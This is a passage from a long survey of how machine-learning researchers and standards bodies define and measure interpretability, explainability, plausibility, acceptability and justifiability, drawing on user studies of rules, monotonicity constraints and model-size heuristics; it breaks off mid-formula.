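Porcedda trained an SVM on the iris data and extracted if-then rules with an average complexity of 3. He calls the SVM a white box because its mechanism is accessible, although most authors call it a black box, and he sets both I and C to 1. The explainability is about 0.9 for a user who tolerates a complexity of 3 and about 0.37 for one who tolerates only 1. For the second user, interpretability is 1 and understandability is about 0.37, so the two are not the same.

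This is weaker evidence for the distinction than it looks, because anyone can make two terms differ by giving them different formulas. Porcedda chose the shape of the curve and did not estimate how much complexity users tolerate. His value for completeness is also generous, because the extracted rules only approximate the SVM's boundary.

### Merging the terms or keeping them apart

The case for merging the terms is mainly practical. Sokol and Flach list seventeen common terms that researchers often use interchangeably without defining them. Someone looking for ways to test whether doctors understand a model has to search under many of these terms, then work out whether papers that use different ones measured the same thing. Most of the terms are ultimately about whether a person understands something, so researchers could often use the same tasks to measure all of them.

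Leblanc and Germain argue that interpretability is a characteristic of a particular trained model, while explainability is a family of methods for getting information about one, so neither can replace the other. They also argue that each provides information that the other can't. For instance, a decision tree does not show which training examples influenced it most, and they know of no explanation technique that conveys how a complicated training algorithm works.

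Some of their other examples are less convincing. They say that interpretability cannot provide counterfactuals, which describe how a case would have to change to get a different prediction. But anyone can find one by reading the iris tree. The tree classifies a flower with a petal 5 centimetres long and 1.5 centimetres wide as a Virginica, and would have classified it as a Versicolor if the petal had been 4.9 centimetres long.

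The practical argument is persuasive for understandability, comprehensibility and intelligibility, which we can treat as synonyms of interpretability with little loss. It fails for explainability whenever the explanation could misdescribe the model, because using one term for both would hide the need to measure fidelity. Markus and colleagues take a similar position. Their use of "transparent" for a model that is interpretable by itself seems less helpful, since the field also needs a word for whether people can get information about a system at all.

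### Official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. Explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". Interpretability is the meaning of the output in the context of the system's purpose. According to NIST, transparency can show what happened, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why.

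The background to this distinction is *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for NIST. Broniatowski gives the example of a "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

Interpretability in this sense is quite different from understanding how a model works. A driver can know what the light means without knowing how the software works, so even a black box can be interpretable. The distinction would also affect measurements, because many drivers could say what to do next but far fewer could say what had triggered the light. Broniatowski concludes from psychological research that people differ systematically in how much they rely on detailed explanations or on the general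 meaning, so the results would also depend on who took part.

NIST suggests improving interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction. The printed sentence does this for the spider network, so, oddly, it would make the network more interpretable by NIST's definition but not by Rudin's. The words "how" and "why" don't reliably separate the two properties either. A driver who asks why the light came on may well want to hear about the fuel flow, which Broniatowski counts as an explanation.

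NIST has changed its wording before. In a draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) defined transparency by whether a system's output is enough to evaluate compliance. It also grouped transparency, explainability and interpretability among the characteristics that people, rather than an automated process, must judge. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), partly by removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which don't affect these definitions. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

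In *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" and use "explainability" for the whole subject. They chose one umbrella term because organisations have to comply with regulations that use different labels. They define explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A note adds that explainability methods include helping people to form interpretations as well as producing explanations.

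The March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC document still makes several distinctions within the umbrella term. It defines intrinsic interpretability as a property of a model whose structure or content contains its decision process in an intelligible form. A structure with millions of parameters usually does not qualify. The draft also gives separate names to the two kinds of black box that Rudin describes. A closed box, such as COMPAS, gives outsiders only its outputs, and an opaque box, such as a large neural network, lacks intrinsic interpretability.

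The draft's definition of transparency is similar to NIST's because it requires appropriate information about a system to reach the relevant people. A well-documented neural network could meet this requirement, but it would not be transparent under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, which requires the model to be understandable by itself.

### Has usage converged?

Researchers have not settled on shared definitions, and some use "explainability" and "interpretability" in opposite ways. *Classifying XAI Methods to Resolve Conceptual Ambiguity* (2025) reports a convention in which explainability uses accessible language for non-experts and interpretability is for technical users. For Broniatowski, detailed explanations are for technical practitioners and interpretations are for everyone else.

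The 2025 article adopts Dib's 2024 distinction between interpretability and explainability. A model is interpretable if a user can grasp its behaviour as a whole, and explainable if each prediction comes with an understandable justification. This distinction changes measurements, as the large tree shows. But researchers already call explanations of one prediction "local" and explanations of the whole model "global", and those words have fewer competing meanings.

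There is more agreement that interpretability depends on the audience. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, Sokol and Flach, and ISO/IEC all include the audience in their accounts. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) do too. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, they argue that the field still lacks a general theory from which to derive methods and measurements, and they propose one that starts from a particular user with a vocabulary of concepts and limited time or computing power. In their theory, a model is interpretable to this user if each concept has the same meaning in the model as it does for the user, the model's output depends only on those concepts, and the model combines them in ways the user can follow.

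Barbiero and colleagues turn each requirement into a mathematical constraint and score a model by how much it violates the constraint. To test the spider network, a researcher could erase the web from a picture but leave the spider. If the label changed, and webs were not among the concepts the network shared with the entomologist, the network would violate the requirement about its output, regardless of the sentence it printed.

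Even this theory allows more than one definition of interpretability. Barbiero and colleagues compare their requirements to Euclid's postulates, because a different set gives a different but consistent theory. Scores for models judged under different sets would therefore not be comparable, even if papers called them all "interpretability".

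## Why might users reject a model they understand?

A two-leaf decision tree that tests only whether the patient has a fever is about as easy to understand as a model can be, but according to the computer scientist Tapio Elomaa, doctors would not accept it. This is the three-node tree that Bibal and Frénay took from Freitas's position paper.

The example comes from a dispute about accuracy. Holte (1993) tested rules that classify every case by a single attribute and argued that very simple rules often perform well on the datasets that machine-learning researchers commonly use. Elomaa replied in *In Defense of C4.5* (1994), named after a program that grows decision trees with many levels, that the small loss of accuracy was still significant and that such limited classifiers had other deficiencies.

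Doctors could therefore have two reasons to reject the fever tree. They might expect it to be wrong too often, since many illnesses don't cause a fever. Or they might believe its accuracy figure and still want more from a diagnosis. Acceptability would require more than understanding and accuracy only if the second reason applied, and we can't tell from the example whether it does. Bibal and Frénay write only that experts "could" reject such a tree, which is a plausible guess about doctors.

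Elomaa also wrote, in his thesis *Tools and Techniques for Decision Tree Learning* (1996), that experts will consider a classifier unreliable if they do not fully understand it. Together, his two remarks imply that understanding is necessary for an expert to accept a classifier, but not sufficient.

### Doctors who wanted longer rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision-tree program's rules as too short. The experts preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each attribute separately and combines the results. These explanations listed every attribute's weight, grouped by whether it supported the diagnosis or counted against it. Freitas reports a similar complaint from medical experts who preferred larger trees because the short ones described the patient too poorly.

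Ryszard Michalski's 1983 distinction between discriminative and characteristic rules helps explain why users might reject a model they understand. A *discriminative* rule, such as "an animal with a trunk is an elephant", separates one class from the others as quickly as possible. A *characteristic* rule lists what the members of a class have in common, for example that an elephant is heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk. Most rule-learning programs look for discriminative rules. A doctor may easily understand such a rule and still object that it ignores most of what she knows about the patient.

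In 2003, Gamberger and Lavrač tried to remedy this by leaving the learned rule unchanged and listing "supporting factors" beside it, meaning other attributes that differ markedly between patients with and without the disease. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, medical experts found the rules more plausible with these additions. The rule was no easier to apply and there was more to read, so the improvement probably didn't come from understanding the rule better. This is better evidence than the fever tree that acceptance can change without a change in understanding, though Fürnkranz and colleagues give no figures.

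A team could measure acceptability separately from understanding by having doctors classify practice patients with a decision tree and then offering them the tree for use on the ward. Doctors who classify the patients correctly but decline the offer have rejected a model they understand, at least well enough to apply it. If the team told half of the doctors the tree's error rate, it could also find out how many refusals were about accuracy.

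### Forty-one rules and 29,050 rules

Freitas also describes one user who was overwhelmed by 41 rules and another who went through 29,050 rules to find 220 interesting ones.

*Discovering Communicable Scientific Knowledge from Spatio-Temporal Data* (Schwabacher and Langley, 2001) describes a team of Earth scientists who wanted to predict a satellite measure of vegetation from temperature and rainfall. Their published model had two linear equations, one for warmer places and one for cooler places, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the real values. A commercial program called Cubist raised the correlation to 0.91 with 41 rules, each with its own linear equation. The scientists were pleased with the higher correlation but had difficulty interpreting the rules, because some clearly made no sense and the number of them was overwhelming.

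So the scientists had rejected a model they couldn't understand, which makes this a failure of interpretability. It could also be fixed with fairly little loss of accuracy, because Cubist could produce 12 rules with a correlation of 0.90, seven with 0.89, or two with 0.85.

Schwabacher and Langley also drew a world map showing where each rule in a six-rule model applied. The scientists found the map very interesting because they could recognise many of the Earth's major climatic and topographical features, and because it gave them clues to what each rule meant scientifically. The map did not change the model's predictions, so interestingness can depend on how a model is represented as well as on the model itself. In this case, interestingness and understanding seem to have improved together.

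The person with 29,050 rules was looking for discoveries and could read one rule, discard it and go on to the next, whereas the Earth scientists needed to see how 41 equations fitted together into one account of the world's vegetation. The number of rules people will accept depends on what they want to do with them, so no fixed limit on rules can determine whether a model is usable.

The user found fewer than 1% of the rules interesting. We can tell little from this figure about the other 28,830, which may have been familiar, trivial or incomprehensible. To measure interestingness separately from comprehension, a researcher would have to ask the user to apply each rule to an example, and then ask whether the rule was new to them and whether they cared about it. A rule is understood but uninteresting only if the user can apply it but already knew it or doesn't care about it.

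Usability needs to be measured separately from understanding, because people's speed and satisfaction can get worse while their understanding stays the same. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) summarises the 2018 experiments in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* as showing that more complex explanations made people slower and less satisfied, but not necessarily less accurate. A person who reaches the right answer slowly has understood the explanation, but it may still be useless to them in an emergency department. Another measure of usability is whether people are still using the model a month after they first receive it.

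### Do longer rules seem more plausible?

Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it. They suspected that longer rules may be more convincing than shorter ones, all else being equal. They tested this in five crowdsourcing experiments, in which 390 participants from the United States, Britain and Canada made 2,958 judgements.

The first three experiments used pairs of rules that a computer had learned, usually one short and one long. The two rules in a pair covered about the same number of cases and were mostly about equally accurate. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the long rule classified it as edible if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, exactly one ring and a brown spore print. Participants rated which rule was more plausible on a five-point scale, from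 strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. Fürnkranz and colleagues picked topics that ordinary people could follow but couldn't reliably judge, so that participants would have to rely on common sense.

Fürnkranz and colleagues measured the relationship between rule length and preference with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 (people consistently prefer the shorter rule) to 0 (no tendency) to 1 (people consistently prefer the longer one). In the first experiment, they collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules. In the second, they repeated the experiment with an extra check on how participants understood the word "and", and they report its results for the two datasets where longer rules had done better.

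| What the rules predict | Pairs | τ, first experiment | τ, with the check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of living in a city | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents in a country | 80 | 0.05 | Not given |
| How well critics rate a film | 32 | −0.01 | Not given |

Participants significantly preferred longer rules about mushrooms and cities, and had no clear preference between longer and shorter rules about traffic or films. However, the largest effect, for mushrooms, comes from only ten pairs of rules.

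The *conjunction fallacy* motivated the second experiment. In a study by Tversky and Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An extra condition can make a description sound more like the person while making it less likely to be true, and an extra condition in a rule may have the same effect.

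Another possible cause is that people misread "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party means both groups, not only the colleagues who are also friends. A participant who reads a rule this way will think that each condition adds more mushrooms, when in fact it excludes some. To check for this, the second experiment included questions that participants could answer correctly only if they noticed that two conditions in a rule could never both be true. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules about cities disappeared, but the preference for longer rules about mushrooms fell only a little, by an amount that could easily be chance.

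Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that misreading "and" explains part of the preference. This is plausible, but the check also changed who took part. The share of people failing the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the second group may have been more careful in general. Either way, some participants in the first experiment had probably not understood the rules they were choosing between, so the experiment partly measured whether people could read the rules as well as how convincing they found them.

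The third experiment added figures on each rule's performance to the pairs of film rules. In one pair, the shorter rule predicted bad ratings for English-language films and was right about 518 of 995, or 52%. The longer rule applied only to English-language films released in 2010 and was right about 29 of 55, or 53%. The second percentage is much less reliable, since one more mistake would have brought it down to 51%. Participants favoured rules with higher percentages (τ = 0.24) but ignored the number of films. Psychologists call this *insensitivity to sample size*. It could give longer rules an advantage in practice, because they tend to cover fewer cases and fit them more closely.

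In the fourth experiment, other participants rated how relevant individual conditions or attributes were to the outcome. For cities, people preferred rules whose conditions seemed more relevant, and the relevance of a rule's most relevant condition predicted their preferences slightly better than the average relevance did (τ = 0.31 against 0.29). For mushrooms, preference correlated positively with the relevance of the most relevant attribute (0.27) and slightly negatively with the average (−0.11). One convincing condition may be enough to make people prefer a rule, and a long rule has more chances to include one. Some of these ratings came from very few people, and only six rated the traffic attributes.

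The fifth experiment tested the *recognition heuristic*, the tendency to favour things one has heard of. For example, people often guess that Hong Kong has more inhabitants than Chongqing, although Chongqing has about four times as many. Fürnkranz and colleagues estimated how well known each condition was from the importance of its Wikipedia article in the network of links between articles. They found no significant relationship between this measure and plausibility.

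Whether people accept a rule can depend more on its content than on its length. In an earlier study by Paulheim, people rated "host city of the Olympic Summer Games" highly as a reason for good quality of living, but gave low ratings to a longer rule that required at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. Paulheim also observed that people trust a rule more if its conditions belong together. They would accept a rule about European capitals of culture with many book publishers, but were less convinced by a rule about capitals of culture with many airlines.

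These findings concern how believable a rule sounds, which is narrower than user acceptance. Fürnkranz and colleagues initially defined plausibility as user acceptance, but they told participants that "plausible" meant seeming reasonable, probable or likely to be true. None of the participants had to use a rule for anything, and Fürnkranz and colleagues list the lack of expert users as a limitation. Someone might well find the four-condition mushroom rule more believable and still not trust either rule enough to eat a mushroom.

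### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader and faithful if it accurately describes what the model does. The imaginary spider network's sentence about eight legs was plausible but not faithful, because the network was responding to the web.

The two kinds of explanation that pleased doctors differ in how faithful they are to the model. The naive Bayes classifier's list of weights was long because the classifier used all those attributes. Gamberger and Lavrač's supporting factors were not part of the rule, which would have given the same diagnosis without them. These factors are harmless, and probably useful, if the doctor knows that they are background. If she thinks the model used them, they make the explanation more convincing but less faithful.

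Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, require an explanation to be accurate as well as easy to understand, much as Markus and colleagues do. But they define trustworthiness as a system's ability "to be trusted by the user", which doesn't require the trust to be deserved. A system with convincing but false explanations could therefore be highly trustworthy by their definition.

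Researchers have to measure plausibility by asking people and faithfulness by testing the model itself, for example by erasing the web from the picture of the spider. A developer who chose explanations by readers' ratings alone would have a reason to include a familiar, relevant-looking condition even if the model didn't use it.

### Acceptance without understanding

People also accept models they don't understand. Hong and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and others in which users of clinical decision-support systems relied too much on the system's recommendations over their own expertise. They also cite Kaur and others, who found that data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much. The second finding is more worrying because these users had technical training and the tools were meant to help them understand models.

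Showing people how a model works doesn't reliably correct this. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, the experiment with 3,800 participants, found that a transparent model could even make people worse at correcting its mistakes.

Trust between people may be part of the explanation. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, who described interpretability as a way to build trust between data scientists and the rest of the organisation, as well as trust in the model. A manager might then approve a model because she trusts the team that explained it to her, even if she couldn't apply it to a single case. That would be an ordinary way to make a decision, but a researcher couldn't use her approval to judge how interpretable the model was.

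More recent work still often assumes that understanding leads to adoption. Paterakis and colleagues write that a lack of transparency undermines trust and is a significant barrier to adoption. In their example, engineers hand over a ranked list of influential variables and think they have explained the model, but the decision-makers want to know why one variable matters more than another and what would happen if they intervened. Without answers, the decision-makers may dismiss a technically sound model as a black box. This account of how projects fail is plausible, but Paterakis and colleagues did not test it, and the studies of over-reliance show that people can also trust a model too readily.

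"Trust" also has more than one meaning. Hong and colleagues cite Zachary Lipton's observation that it can mean anything from faith that a model will perform accurately to a detailed understanding of how the model works. Trust in the second sense follows from understanding by definition, so it is worth asking whether understanding leads to trust only in the first sense.

### Studies that ask only for a preference

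To separate acceptability from interpretability, a study needs evidence that users understood the model, beyond their verdict on it. Kononenko's doctors come fairly close to providing this, because they complained about what the rules left out, which suggests that they had followed them. The clinicians who relied too heavily on recommendations are the opposite case, since they accepted advice without a sound basis for judging it. The fever tree only illustrates the distinction, and people failed to understand the 41 rules.

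Asking people which model they prefer can't separate how well they understand a model from how convincing they find it. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson showed pairs of models to 100 students and asked which was more understandable. The students tended to choose the larger models for data on labour negotiations, which they were expected to know something about, and the smaller ones for data on contact lenses, which they were expected to know little about. The larger models may have been clearer to students who knew the subject, or the students may have found them more convincing and called that "understandable".

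Fürnkranz and colleagues asked participants directly about plausibility, so they were less likely to mistake it for understanding. But in their first experiment, they could not tell whether a participant who chose the longer rule found it more convincing or had misread "and". Asking every participant to apply both rules to a few mushrooms before choosing would have helped.

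## What does it mean for a model to be justifiable?

A model is justifiable if it agrees with what people already know about its subject. Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues proposed judging classifiers by their justifiability as well as their accuracy and comprehensibility in *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (2011). They introduced a metric for justifiability and applied it to credit scoring and to customer churn, the loss of customers to competitors. Verbeke, a co-author of that paper, adds in *Profit driven data mining in massive customer networks* (2012) that users are reluctant to adopt a model that contradicts domain knowledge and may refuse to use it.

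Experts know far more than a program can check, so researchers usually reduce their knowledge to *monotonicity constraints*, which state the direction a prediction may move when an attribute increases. For example, a higher price should not raise the predicted chance that a customer buys something, and a larger tumour should not lower the predicted chance that a cancer returns. Suppose two cases x and x′ are the same except that x′ has a higher value on one attribute. A positive constraint on that attribute requires f(x′) ≥ f(x), where f is the model's prediction, and a negative constraint requires f(x′) ≤ f(x).

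These constraints are easy to satisfy because they allow the prediction to stay the same. A model that refuses every loan application satisfies all of them. Justifiability therefore means little unless the model is also reasonably accurate.

### Scoring a rule with the wrong sign

Suppose a lender uses this rule list:

- approve anyone who earns at least €40,000
- approve anyone who earns at least €20,000 and has missed three or more payments
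- refuse everyone else

The middle rule has the wrong sign. An applicant on €30,000 gets the loan after missing three payments but not after missing two.

To calculate justifiability, Martens and colleagues convert the rules into a decision table, which lists the possible combinations of conditions and the outcome of each. Verbeke objects that this conversion makes the check hard to automate. His own method, RULEM, divides the range of each attribute at every threshold in the rules. For the lender, this produces six cells, and all the applicants in a cell get the same decision:

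| Income | 0–2 missed payments | 3 or more missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Under €20,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| €20,000 to €39,999 | Refuse | Approve |
| €40,000 or more | Approve | Approve |

The lender sets two constraints: a higher income must not turn an approval into a refusal, and more missed payments must not turn a refusal into an approval. Two cells conflict if they differ only in one constrained attribute and their decisions go the wrong way. The conflict score of a cell g is the number of other cells it conflicts with, and the score of the whole rule list R is the sum over its n cells:

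C(R) = C(g₁) + C(g₂) + … + C(gₙ)

The only conflict here is between the two cells in the middle row. Each scores 1, so the list scores 2. Deleting the bad rule lowers the score to 0.

A score above 0 reliably shows a violation, but its size is hard to interpret. Suppose the lender added a redundant rule that approves anyone who earns at least €30,000 and has missed three or more payments. Every applicant would get the same decision as before, but the new threshold would split the middle row in two and double the score to 4. The score also doesn't depend on how many applicants are in the bad cell. Verbeke uses the score to find and repair violations, and derives two separate measures of justifiability from the same technique. When comparing two models, it would make sense to weight each conflict by the number of people it affects.

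### Imposing the constraints

Researchers can also prevent violations rather than score them afterwards. Some rule learners consider only conditions that point in the permitted direction, and some neural networks restrict the signs of their connection weights. RULEM adds rules to the finished model to override cells that violate the constraints, without changing the learning program. These are *hard* constraints, which the final model can't violate. *Soft* constraints steer the program towards a model that satisfies them but allow exceptions, which is sensible if the expert is unsure or the data might support an unexpected relationship. AntMiner+, a rule learner based on the way ants find paths, offers both kinds.

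Many different models can satisfy the same constraints. Verbeke gives a fictional rule set that rates companies A, B or C on their profits and solvency. A company with low profits gets a B if its solvency is 1.5 but only a C if its solvency is 2.5. One repair gives an A to every company with a solvency of at least 2. Another removes the B rating and keeps the A only for companies with profits of at least 1 and a solvency of at least 3. Both repaired rule sets are perfectly justifiable by the conflict score, yet the company with low profits and a solvency of 2.5 gets an A under the first and a C under the second.

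Verbeke used a public dataset of telephone customers, about 14% of whom had left, to measure the effect of hard constraints. He ran AntMiner+ with and without constraints on ten random divisions of the data, and repeated this with three altered versions of the training data. *Oversampling* repeats the records of customers who left, so that they make up more of the training data. *ALBA* replaces the true classes with an SVM's predictions and adds artificial cases near the SVM's boundary.

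| Training data | Accuracy, without → with constraints | Departing customers identified, without → with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.9% → 90.7% | 37.1% → 36.3% |
| Oversampled | 93.2% → 92.6% | 65.8% → 68.0% |
| ALBA | 92.8% → 91.3% | 54.0% → 41.3% |
| ALBA and oversampled | 92.5% → 91.5% | 74.4% → 63.1% |

The constrained rules lost at most about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, but accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that predicts that nobody will leave is right about 86% of the time. The company mainly wants to find the customers who are about to leave, and with the ALBA data the constrained rules missed many more of them. One possible reason is that the SVM was unconstrained, so its predictions may have contained patterns that the rules were not allowed to copy.

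Without constraints, Ripper, another rule learner, produced some counterintuitive rules. Suppose two customers on the international plan have each called customer service four times and used 200 daytime and 200 evening minutes. Ripper's rules predict that the one who pays nothing for international calls will leave and that the one who pays $10 will stay. Verbeke plausibly expects users to discard such rules, but he did not ask any users.

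The constraints can also be wrong. Verbeke's list of expected signs has a minus for calls to customer service, which means customers who call more should be less likely to leave. Yet one of the constrained rules predicts that certain customers will leave if they have called more than three times. The minus is probably a misprint, since people often call customer service to complain. If it isn't, the rule violates the constraint.

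### Which rules would neurologists follow?

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, asked two neurologists to judge rules for detecting early dementia. Freitas cites this study as evidence that experts care about more than a model's size. The rules came from FOCL, a rule learner that Pazzani had helped develop, and used patients' age, sex, education and answers to two standard memory and reasoning tests. Some rules treated wrong answers as a sign of health. One classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street.

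Pazzani and colleagues give two explanations for such rules. Each condition that FOCL adds leaves fewer patients to learn from, and in a small group a meaningless pattern can look informative by chance. Several conditions may also be about equally informative, and FOCL may then pick a strange one over a sensible one.

If these explanations are right, constraints should reduce accuracy very little, and in this study they didn't reduce it at all. Over 50 trials, FOCL was 90.6% accurate without constraints and 90.7% accurate with them. The average rule list had 4.65 conditions and 2.13 violations without constraints, and 4.30 conditions and no violations with them. When Pazzani and colleagues reversed every constraint, so that old age counted as evidence against dementia, accuracy fell only to 88.1%. Measuring accuracy on a test set would therefore do little to reveal that a rule list was medically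 absurd.

Each neurologist saw 32 rule lists in random order and rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow each one when screening patients. Half of the lists had been learned with constraints.

| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and violations | 0.43 | 0.62 |
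| Strength of correlation between rating and number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of rules | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Both neurologists preferred the lists without violations, and their ratings followed the number of violations more closely than the length of the list. The first neurologist had worked on the project for about a year and knew its goal was to produce comprehensible rules. The second had no connection with the project, so their agreement is fairly convincing.

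The evidence about length is weaker. FOCL had shortened all the lists, and the average length differed by less than 10% between the two groups. The neurologists never had to choose between a short list and one with 50 conditions, so they might well care more about length than the correlations suggest.

Pazzani and colleagues conclude that consistency with prior knowledge makes rules more comprehensible, but they asked neurologists how willing they were to follow the rules. A neurologist can understand the rule about the date and reject it because they understand it. The study is therefore better evidence that justifiability affects acceptability than that it affects comprehensibility. However, removing the violations did not win over the second neurologist, who rated the constrained lists only 2.38 out of 10 on average.

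Pazzani's slides on the same work, *Comprehensible Data Mining*, put the accuracy of neurologists at about 85% and of general practitioners at about 60%. If those figures are comparable with FOCL's, the neurologists were reluctant to follow rules that were more accurate than neurologists are. In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), the same team added a second problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability. Again, the constrained rules were at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

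### Asthma and pneumonia

A model can contradict experts and still describe the data correctly. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. A rule learner found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying, the opposite of what doctors would expect.

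Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. The rule that they were at lower risk was therefore correct for patients who received that treatment. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

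The dementia rules conflicted with medical knowledge because of chance patterns that constraints could remove without reducing accuracy. The asthma rule would probably have held for any number of new patients from the same hospitals, so a constraint against it would have made the model slightly less accurate on the test set but much safer to use. A lender or a hospital can't tell from a model's accuracy which of these situations it is in.

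Verbeke describes a way to check a constraint against the data, Daniels and Velikova's *degree of monotonicity*. It looks at pairs of cases in which one has values at least as high as the other on every attribute, and measures the share of these pairs in which the outcome goes in the expected direction. A value near 1 supports a positive constraint, a value near 0 suggests that the true relation runs the other way, and a value near 0.5 suggests no relation or a mixture of the two. A low value for a constraint that every expert believes in is a reason to investigate how people collected the data. The experts may be wrong, or, as with asthma, their own actions may have changed the outcomes.

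Treating every violation as a fault would also keep people from learning anything surprising. Verbeke acknowledges that constraints can hide interesting and unexpected patterns, and Pazzani and colleagues thought violations might lead to new insights if accurate predictions required them. A soft constraint, or a list of violations for an expert to review, avoids this problem better than a hard constraint.

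Experts sometimes record their knowledge in more detail than a list of signs. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability and Continuity*, compare models with the protocols doctors already follow, which are often sets of rules. They are concerned about consistency and continuity of care, even when the model is more accurate than the protocol. Such a comparison can identify the patients for whom the model and the protocol disagree, but someone still has to decide which is right.

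### Can a black box be justifiable?

A program can check a network against written constraints even if nobody understands the network, so Bibal and Frénay's arrow from interpretability to justifiability doesn't always hold. Verbeke makes the weaker claim that people who demand justifiability will typically need comprehensibility too, "although not necessarily", because a black box takes extra processing to check. He also recommends automatic checks for very large rule sets, since a person reading them could easily miss a violation.

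Testing a black box by changing one input at a time can find violations but usually can't rule them out, because there are too many possible applicants to test them all. A rule list has a limited number of cells, so RULEM can check every one. However, some neural networks are built so that they can't violate a constraint. Sill published a design in 1998 that restricts the connection weights to guarantee that the output never falls when an input rises. Such a network could satisfy all of a lender's constraints even if no one at the bank could understand it.

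Interpretability matters more for knowledge that nobody has written down. In the pneumonia project, the most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided not to use it on patients. They had found the asthma problem only because they could read the other program's rules, and they worried that the network had learned other dangerous patterns they didn't know about.

Doctors could perhaps have found the asthma problem without those rules by stating which way they expected each input to move the network's prediction and having a program test each expectation. This works for a table with a few dozen named attributes. It would not have helped with the chest X-ray network that responded to the word "portable", because its inputs were pixels, and doctors have no expectations about the effect of a single pixel.

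### Justifying a decision

In research on explanation, "justification" can also mean an account of why a decision is a good one, which may or may not describe how the system reached it. Biran and Cotton (2017) use the word this way in *Explanation and Justification in Machine Learning*, and Miller adopts their distinction between justification and explanation in his review. Suppose a network refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and a bank employee points out that the applicant's debts are five times her income. The employee has given a good justification for the refusal but has not explained how the network reached it.

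A justification in this sense applies to a single decision, whereas Martens and colleagues treat justifiability as a property of a model. The model that refuses everybody is justifiable in their sense because it satisfies every monotonicity constraint, but many of its refusals have no good justification. Most decisions made by the lender's rule list with the wrong sign are easy to defend, even though the list itself is not justifiable.

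The two senses also require different evidence. To measure justifiability, a researcher compares the model's behaviour with a list of constraints. To judge the employee's justification, the researcher would check whether the debts are real and whether they are a good reason to refuse a loan, and could ignore the model. The justification misleads the applicant only if they believe it is the network's actual reason. It would not satisfy a law that requires the lender to disclose the main features its model used.

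*Logical analysis of data* (2011) uses "justifiability" in another sense, for a property of rule-based classifiers that concerns the type of information a program extracts from its training data. This definition doesn't mention prior knowledge, so a paper may report "justifiable" rules without comparing them with anything an expert believes.

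## How can interpretability be scored without users?

Researchers have long scored interpretability without asking anyone to read the model, much as a program can score the conflicts in a lender's rules. Bibal and Frénay call this the heuristic approach, and the most common heuristic is the size of the model.

### Counting the parts of a model

Researchers score a decision tree by its number of leaves, its total number of nodes, or its depth, which is the largest number of tests between the top of the tree and a leaf. They score a set of rules by the number of rules or the number of conditions in them, and a linear model by the number of nonzero coefficients (weights), because an attribute with a weight of zero has no effect on the total.

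Freitas gives an example of a decision tree and a rule set that predict a disease. The tree has 6 leaves, 10 nodes and a depth of 2, while the rule set has 3 rules with 3 conditions. The rule set looks much smaller, but it disagrees with the tree about an old non-smoker with a positive blood test. A tree of depth 2 tests at most two things about any patient, so it can't take all three facts into account. Because the tree and the rule set classify some patients differently, their sizes can't show that rules are more compact than trees. For a fair comparison, we could rewrite the tree as rules. Each of its 6 leaves lies below two tests, so we would get 6 rules with 12 conditions, and every patient would keep the same diagnosis.

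A count of rules also ignores how many of them someone has to read for a particular case. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes a measure called CREP, which is the average number of conditions per case:

CREP = N(r₁) × c(r₁) + N(r₂) × c(r₂) + …

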